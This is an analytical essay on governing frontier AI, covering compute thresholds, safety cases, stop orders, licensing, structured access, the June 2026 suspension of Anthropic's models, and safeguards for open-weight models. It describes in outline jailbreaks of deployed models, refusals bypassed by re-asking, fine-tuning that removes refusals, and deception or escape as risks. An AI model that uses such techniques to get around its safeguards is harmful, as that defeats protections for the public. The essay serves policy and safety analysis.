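The four companies in METR's exercise could withdraw at any time because no law required them to take part. A law could remove that choice, but "authority over training" covers powers of different strengths. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are to receive notice of a training run, to demand a safety case before it starts, to set conditions while it continues, to order it to stop, and to forbid any run without a licence.

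### Notice of a run

A duty to notify would require Heron's makers to tell the authority in advance how large a run they planned, where it would take place and when it would begin. This is the first step in the phased plan Haydn Belfield sets out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He notes that until recently governments learned of a new frontier model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. The main value of notice, which doesn't prevent anything by itself, is that any large unreported run becomes a violation, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the American plan of 1946.

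The authority still needs a way to find unreported runs. In Belfield's plan, auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports of how customers use the chips. They might also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a hidden training run would respond late, and the auditor would learn that it was busy but not what it was computing. A late response would be a reason to inspect but not proof of a hidden run, since the chip may be serving customers.

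A notice requirement gives officials little power. They would know companies' plans, which would be very valuable to rivals, but they couldn't stop a company from carrying them out. The burden on companies is also light if each trains a frontier model only once or twice a year, as Belfield assumes. That assumption is out of date because developers now put the same model through many rounds of reinforcement learning. A law could deal with this by requiring one notice per model and an update whenever the total computation had grown by, say, a tenth.

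### A safety case before training

Belfield expects notification to develop into a duty to submit a safety case, which would cover the model's expected abilities and risks, the security of its weights, and the plans for testing it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the case, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. If approval isn't required, the authority mainly learns why the company believes the run is safe, and can later check whether the company did what it described. The duty might also prevent some accidents, because a company that has to explain in writing how it will isolate its agents may discover that it has no good answer.

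The safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far are poorly suited to this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares them with safety cases in older industries such as nuclear power, where Britain introduced them in 1965. Engineers in those industries begin the safety case when they begin the design, and revise it until the system is scrapped. Most of the AI versions begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests haven't found anything dangerous. But an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. A safety case that ignores those decisions can become "paper safety", a document that merely justifies what the company already planned to do.

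Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that starts from the claim that the model won't lead to a catastrophe and divides this into two dangers: the model might deceive its developers, or it might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the developer lists its controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with the evidence for each. For weapons, the developer would first record that the pretraining text contains some dangerous knowledge and that nobody can remove all of it. It would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add another kind of training because the first is imperfect, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

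Feakins and colleagues object to a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one step affect all the others. A law based on this criticism would have the company open a single safety case before training and keep it up to date, rather than submit unrelated documents before training and before release. The authority would review the case at fixed points.

The criticism is fair, but engines are an imperfect comparison. An engineer can explain why a thicker blade is less likely to break, whereas AI developers often can't explain why one training method produces a more honest model than another. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine, so tests matter more. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's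 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that the most important duties in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that don't exist yet.

Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so they must keep adding precautions until the burden of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would instead require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

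Suppose that, in invented units, Heron has benefits of 100 and a risk of 60, and that a precaution with a burden of 5 would cut the risk to 20. Heron passes the American test without the precaution, but the British rule would require it. The British rule seems better for training, where precautions that impose little burden, such as cutting off internet access, are often available. But it runs into difficulty when the possible harm is human extinction, because almost no precaution then looks disproportionate.

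### Conditions, stop orders and licences

During the run, an authority could require the company to contain the model, keep records, test intermediate copies and protect the weights. For security, Belfield points to RAND's five-level scale. When he wrote, no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not a hostile state. Such requirements can prevent harm without halting the work, but they also give the authority a say in how a company does its engineering, and someone has to check compliance.

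Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would do much of the checking. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one and let it see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It would assess how the developer manages risk in general but would not approve individual training runs.

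Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods, while a statute would freeze them. But each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, and because few developers would need one, losing a single client could ruin a verifier's business. The bill's main protection is that the department must revoke a verifier's licence if its independence is compromised. The department must also revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer hadn't fixed it.

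Officials can order a run stopped when conditions have failed, but they need information from the weaker powers to know when to do so. The strength of this power depends on who can use it and on what grounds. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

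Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would allow only a federal judge to halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

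Involving a judge makes it harder for officials to punish a company the governing party dislikes, and the delay may be small, because American federal judges can issue emergency orders within hours. The judge would still depend on experts from the department and the company to understand the danger. The draft has a bigger weakness for misalignment. As Baker Botts describes it, the draft lets the government block a model's release or use but doesn't mention training. That would be less authority than Amodei asked for in November.

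The FRONTIER Act mentions development, but its definitions don't make clear how early the Secretary could act. It defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. On a literal reading, a model could pose an imminent catastrophic risk today even if the harm were a year away, though a court might well require a more urgent threat. But the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A run that had used only half that amount might not yet involve a frontier model, so the Secretary might be able to stop late reinforcement learning but not early pretraining. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

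A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests.

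If a training run requires a licence, it can't begin until officials approve it, whereas a run that needs no licence continues unless they order it to stop. Licensing therefore lets the authority prevent harm before it has any evidence of danger, but it also lets an understaffed or hostile office hold a company back just by not responding. The FDA's 30-day deadline for objecting to a human trial is a useful compromise. The same rule for training runs would let officials veto a run but not hold it up indefinitely.

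Licences can also include requirements that have little to do with the danger. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, modelled on the supervision of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and a smaller one from a new agency. Companies would have to give board seats to union and public-interest representatives, and couldn't own both AI systems and the infrastructure behind them. These may be good ideas, but they show how much a government can require of companies that need its permission to operate. A charter is also an imprecise way to control misalignment, because it would last ten years and a company could train dozens of very different models in that time, though high-risk systems would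 need separate approval before release.

### Which runs the law should cover

All these powers need a rule about which runs they apply to. The danger depends on what a model can do, but nobody knows that for certain until after training, so lawmakers have mostly set thresholds based on the amount of computation used. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act use a threshold of 10²⁶.

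A common rule of thumb puts the computation for pretraining at

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another four. If Heron has a trillion weights and its makers train it on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the American threshold.

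During reinforcement learning, Heron generates 2 trillion tokens while attempting tasks, which takes two operations per weight for each token, and then learns from them, which takes six. This adds 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶, so Heron is covered only if the law counts reinforcement learning. California's law and the FRONTIER Act do count it. The EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for a model's training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubts that this wording captures the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless officials interpret it quite broadly.

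Even a broad count of training computation excludes computation at the time of use. Heron uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as many and may solve a much harder problem, but it is no closer to the threshold. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold with a smaller model that thinks for longer. Caputo adds that if capability depends less on very large pretraining runs, many more companies could produce frontier models, and regulators could no longer rely on knowing who the few leaders are.

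Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the risk. A rule against a fixed danger, such as detailed help with biological weapons, needs a threshold that falls as algorithms improve. A rule for the newest and least understood models needs one that rises, or it will soon cover models that people have used safely for years. Belfield wants the threshold to rise so that it keeps affecting only a few systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must consider advances in algorithms but can only raise the threshold. A threshold that can only rise makes sense for misalignment, where new problems tend to appear first in the most capable models, but much less sense for misuse, because a criminal can use an older or smaller model if it is good enough.

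Company size is an alternative threshold that doesn't depend on how a model gains its abilities. The FRONTIER Act combines it with the compute threshold. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The highest category raises these amounts to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a company must meet both tests, a laboratory could spend $20 billion on a dangerous model and still avoid the heavier duties if it had no revenue. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by covering companies that train very large models and have either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

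A legal trigger based on measured capability would match the danger best. The EU comes closest to this, since the Commission can designate a model for its high-impact capabilities even if its training fell below the compute threshold. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice, because it gives officials with limited staff a clear cutoff. Capability tests also come too late to decide who must give notice, and a model may hide what it can do. Regulators should probably use compute or spending to decide who must report, and test results during the run to decide who must accept stricter conditions. A company wrongly caught by the reporting threshold would then have to file some paperwork without having to halt its project.

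### The law in December 2026

No law in this table that is already in force lets an official refuse a training run because it is too dangerous.

| Measure | Status | Before or during training | At or after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice to the Commission; risk assessment during development | Report on the model; the Commission can have it withdrawn from the market |
| California SB 53 | In force | No duty specific to training | Public report; incident reports |
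| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Registration of the developer | Public report; incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Emergency stop order | Public report; emergency stop order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Nothing | Ability to shut systems down; stop orders |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Officials can demand code, data and weights | Government testing before release |
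| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | No power to stop training | A judge can halt release or use |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline | Charter for the company | Federal approval for high-risk systems |

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The American state laws deal more with internal use and release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while the government checks their claims, so that later laws can rest on better evidence. New York and Illinois (SB 315) have adopted similar frameworks.

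The federal government has so far relied on requests and promises. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* mentions a White House order in June that asked companies for early access to their models. In September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as a way for them to police themselves. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

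Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November elections, effective in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These changes would bring the bill closer to overseeing training itself. Lieu, now in the House Democratic leadership, wants his shutdown bill passed before the new Congress meets. But Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

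The rewrite would also change who else may regulate. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would also make the Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary did nothing, few others could act. Stricter state laws would survive in the version Trahan summarised on November 19, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of that version hasn't appeared yet.

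### Whether licences protect the largest companies

Neel Guha and colleagues, in their law review essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), warn that licensing can entrench large firms. Established companies can absorb the legal fees, testing and delays that a licence involves, but a newcomer may not survive them. The large companies also have the experts whom a regulator will consult when writing the requirements. If licensing leaves fewer developers, licences meant to prevent misalignment would make power concentration worse.

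Belfield gives the usual reply that a high threshold affects only companies that can already afford a frontier run, and compliance is a small fraction of their total cost. For example, $20 million in compliance costs would add 2% to a $1 billion run. This reply gets weaker as training gets cheaper. At the rate of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, the same performance would cost about $125 million two years later, and the same $20 million would add 16%. A company trying to catch up with the leaders by training more efficiently would pay proportionally much more for compliance than they had.

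The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring outside verification only from the largest developers. But a newcomer's model can be as dangerous as an established company's, so the exemption protects competition but sacrifices some safety. Public money for testing would help newcomers without exempting them. Jayapal's plan does the opposite by funding the new agency through charter fees, although her limits on what AI companies may own are meant to weaken the largest firms.

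Delay may hurt newcomers more than fees do. A company with other income can wait six months for an answer, while one living on investors' money may have to close. A deadline like the FDA's would help if the authority had enough staff to meet it. The objection is much weaker against notification, which costs little and doesn't let officials choose who may compete.

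## Controlling misuse through access to deployed models

A rule about training runs won't stop a criminal gang from misusing an existing model through an account with the company that runs it. But as long as the company keeps the weights on its own servers, every request from the gang has to pass the company's checks. If those checks work well enough, a public authority could prevent misuse by regulating the checks rather than the training.

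### Using a model without holding a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name. AI researchers had been debating which models to publish and which to keep secret. Shevlane thought this choice was too crude, because people who have a model's weights can use it for anything, and people who don't have them can't use it at all. Microsoft researchers tried a compromise with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. A company that hosts a model can instead allow some uses and not others without handing over the model, and can withdraw a permission that turns out to be dangerous.

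Shevlane describes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, such as trained refusals, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls, for instance by retraining the model or by training an imitation on its answers. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these controls.

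### Two requests about a virus

Suppose Heron's maker receives two requests. A scientist at a vaccine company asks for help growing a weakened virus in larger quantities. A man who wants to make a biological weapon asks for almost the same help and claims to work on vaccines.

The scientist's employer has applied for research access. Heron's maker has confirmed that the employer exists, does this kind of research and protects its accounts. The man has an ordinary account with a name and a payment card, which prove very little.

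The next obstacle is Heron's training, in which its developers rewarded it for declining dangerous requests. It would probably refuse if the man openly asked for a weapon, but his question sounds like ordinary science and Heron can't check his story. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this problem of missing context.

A classifier, a smaller AI model that screens requests and answers, only has to recognise that the man is asking about advanced work with viruses. It doesn't have to work out whether he is lying. His account doesn't allow such work, so the company's software passes his question to a weaker model. Heron answers the scientist because her account allows it.

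The company also stores both conversations for a while. If the man keeps rephrasing his question, the company can review his whole account, find a pattern that no single request would show, and suspend him. He then needs a new account, which is harder to get if the company checks identities properly.

Suppose a classifier stops 99% of a user's attempts to get help with a weapon, and each attempt is independent of the others (both are simplifications). If the user can try 100 times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the company suspends the user after five attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. One useful answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but a classifier gives much less protection than its success rate suggests if the company doesn't suspend people who keep testing it.

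The two requests hardly differ in wording, so the company has to rely on what it knows about the people. That works badly in two cases. An honest scientist whose university hasn't applied for access gets the weaker model, just as the man does. And a malicious employee of the vaccine company would pass the identity check and the classifier, so the company could catch him only by checking its records. Vetted people can be dangerous too, as the FBI's finding on the anthrax letters illustrates.

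### One model with two sets of safeguards

OpenAI used structured access when it reserved Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions for trusted testers. Anthropic instead sells one model under two names, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*: anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for their work.

| Task | Ordinary user (Fable 5.1) | Vetted user (Mythos 5.1) |
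|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing code that exploits a flaw | Goes to a weaker Opus model | Open to approved security teams, within the limits of their tier |
| Questions about symptoms or school biology | Mostly allowed | Allowed |
| Research in virology or drug development | Goes to a weaker Opus model | Open to approved life scientists |

Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

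Security professionals apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three tiers since October: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only the Defense tier. Applicants must prove who they are, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation that wants Specialized Access.

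Controlling access to deployed models greatly weakens the case for authority over training as a way to prevent misuse. A model can be too dangerous for the general public but useful to a hospital's security team, and a ban on training it would keep it from both. Refusal training happens before release, but a regulator doesn't have to supervise it, because outside testers can pose as criminals and check whether the finished model refuses. Testing here doesn't depend on the model revealing its own intentions.

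### How well the safeguards hold

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found one for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a better classifier, which blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

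The 99% figure applies to one known technique, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to catch it, so it is a poor guide to how well the safeguards would stop an unreported technique. Attempts to find new techniques are more informative. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Outside testing of Fable 5.1 didn't produce a jailbreak of critical severity either. Anthropic still expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak. None of these results measures the share of all dangerous requests that gets through, which is what an authority would most want to know.

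Strong safeguards also block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one has to look very innocent to get through. At launch, Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards, which blocked almost all questions about biology, were "stricter than would be ideal". The company retrained the biology classifier in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for everyday medical and educational questions. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still got the weaker model.

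Anthropic claims that Fable 5.1 has 60% fewer cybersecurity false alarms than Fable 5, but elsewhere in the same announcement it describes the figure as 60% fewer interventions of any kind. Anthropic also began to allow searches for software flaws, which it had previously blocked, so some of the drop comes from a more permissive rule rather than a more accurate classifier. Allowing these searches may well have been the right decision, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them.

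Some successful jailbreaks are worse than others, and Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score their severity. In the draft, the score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator needs the first of these measures because blocking an answer that a freely available model would also give prevents very little misuse.

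### Checking millions of small requests

Many proposals for controlling AI would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, as banks must identify their depositors. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that identifying these customers is much easier than checking the users of a finished model. A training customer is usually a large, identifiable organisation that commits to a long job, whereas users send enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

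Suppose Heron receives 100 million requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read about a thousand harmless requests for every dangerous one. By comparison, an inspector of training runs might have a few dozen to examine in a year. In practice, a provider has to let software block individual requests and have staff review only the accounts that look suspicious over time.

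The provider may also not know who the user is. If a firm builds a security scanner on Mythos and sells it, the firm's customers give the model its tasks, but Anthropic has vetted only the firm. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval before a verified firm uses its access to serve clients. It accepts applications from firms whose own staff run the model and deliver a finished report, but it hasn't yet opened applications for products that let customers use the model themselves.

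Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models, and finds that 15 rely on technology that a large provider already uses. This is somewhat encouraging, but the rating covers only whether the technology exists. Ansari considers these methods dependable only when the provider cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mainly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

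Monitoring users' requests also invades privacy far more than monitoring training does, because people ask models about their illnesses and their employers' secrets. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has hurt it with customers. Its planned alternative for businesses would store the data on systems the customer controls. Automated monitoring would continue, but by default the customer's own staff would do any human review. This would protect trade secrets well, but a malicious customer would be reviewing its own conversations, so the provider would have to rely more on vetting customers at the start.

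### The suspension of June 2026

The American government learned of the Amazon jailbreak soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a government licence. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which relies on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

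Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* describes as a joint national security review. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

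The government had therefore stopped the use of two finished models almost at once, and later allowed it again, without any authority over how Anthropic trained them. It could do this because the weights were on Anthropic's servers and Anthropic obeyed. As well as restricting customers, the order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading companies might need licences for foreign engineers who develop or maintain AI systems. If officials interpret it that way, a rule about access can also restrict development.

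It is much less clear that the suspension prevented any misuse. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. Nationality is also a poor way to identify criminals. If Anthropic had been able to tell American customers from foreign ones, the order would have let an American hacker keep his account.

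The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown notes that the department had concluded three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Four members of Congress asked who could restore access, by what criteria, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

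### Who decides who gets access

Companies that control misuse by choosing their users become gatekeepers. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he objects that a handful of private companies now decide who may work with the best models and on what. He calls this a "permissioned frontier" and contrasts it with the internet, where people could build new services without a telephone company's permission. He also thinks restricting access this way makes AI less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge the experts.

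Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy on people who seemed to be using its model to develop competing AI. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective for these users without telling them (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of its traffic, and reversed it after researchers protested. Konwinski objects mainly to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make, and less to the decision itself.

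The example is more damaging than the restrictions on hacking and biology would be. Anthropic stood to gain commercially from holding back competitors, and the affected users couldn't have complained about a restriction they didn't know existed. Fable's users find out when a classifier blocks a request about cybersecurity, and they can still use the model for nearly everything else. A law could require companies to make all restrictions visible in this way and forbid them to use safety rules against competitors.

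Shevlane anticipates the gatekeeper objection and answers that companies don't have to write the rules. Governments already decide who may buy alcohol and leave shops to check customers' ages, and they could do the same for AI. He also doubts that publishing a model would spread power evenly. It would let everyone use the model but give nobody a say in how others use it, and people who already have authority may benefit most; an employee, for example, can't start using AI to monitor the boss.

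Konwinski's remedy is a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions shared access to computing power and advanced models. He concedes that it couldn't match the budgets of the largest companies. If it built a model as dangerous as theirs, it would have to restrict access too, but it would still give a scientist whom Anthropic had turned down another place to apply. A criminal can also try several providers, though, so the provider with the laxest checks determines how much protection the public has. An authority would therefore have to set a minimum standard for all providers, which would centralize oversight without requiring centralized development.

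Public eligibility rules would make it easier to hold a gatekeeper to account. Anthropic already publishes its main reasons for rejecting cybersecurity applicants and aims to respond within seven business days. Some of the reasons are very broad, such as the "environment an organization operates in". The company is also more cautious with applicants who mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, and it can narrow or withdraw access later. The published rules don't include a way to appeal.

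An authority could require an appeals process. A rejected applicant would get a specific reason and could take the case to an independent reviewer, who would examine any security evidence in confidence and decide by a fixed date. Reviewers couldn't hear a complaint about every blocked request, so for those the authority might require companies to publish how often they refuse harmless work. The right of appeal would also have to cover the government's part in these decisions. In June, a reviewer who could overrule Anthropic but not the Commerce Department couldn't have restored anyone's access. That month, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

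## How releasing model weights moves misuse control upstream

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, the Commerce Department's order of June 12 would have come three days too late. Anyone with a copy could have kept using it, and neither Anthropic nor the government would have known who had one.

### What a developer gives up

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model which has more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. Taking the files down would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would keep working.

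The developer also loses most of its safeguards. Classifiers run outside the model, so a user can leave them out. Refusals are part of the weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on chosen examples). *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For every model, at least one attack made it far more willing to answer harmful requests while preserving at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test.

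Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

The last dependable ways to control the model are therefore the training choices that determine what it knows and the decision whether to release its weights.

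A developer can release a model in steps. Casper and colleagues suggest offering it to a limited group first, watching for unexpected uses, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happens. A developer could also publish some of the model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody else can run the whole model. Splitting the model this way makes it slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. These steps give the developer more evidence before it publishes the full weights, but it still cannot take them back afterward.

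### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering removes certain texts before training to try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using fairly harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous ones.

Their filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. A small AI classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the documents used in the main part of training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering.

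The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they weren't shown the possible answers. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, adjusting the weights up to 10,000 times. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models that had been protected only after training.

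The attack took only 17 hours on two advanced chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text may be harder, since the harmless stand-in texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. This difficulty probably wouldn't stop a government, though it might stop an amateur.

Filtering also has gaps that more thorough filtering wouldn't close. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies a paper containing it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person with the same search tool could read the paper without the model. But a model might still help by explaining a paper that its user couldn't follow. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics, and it stopped the models from using supplied papers. However, no combination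 of defences withstood attackers who both supplied the papers and fine-tuned the model.

Filtering training data seems to work for specialised facts but not for general behaviour. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably produce a model that resists harmful requests, perhaps because being abusive or obedient takes no rare knowledge. Filtering is also unlikely to help much against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It can fail even in areas where it should work. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far weaker than frontier models, which may be better at inferring what was filtered out.

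### Making a model hard to retrain

Other methods change the model's training so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Their developers often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best fail after several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

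Research in 2026 has moved these defences earlier, into pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, and discarding those documents would also remove good text.

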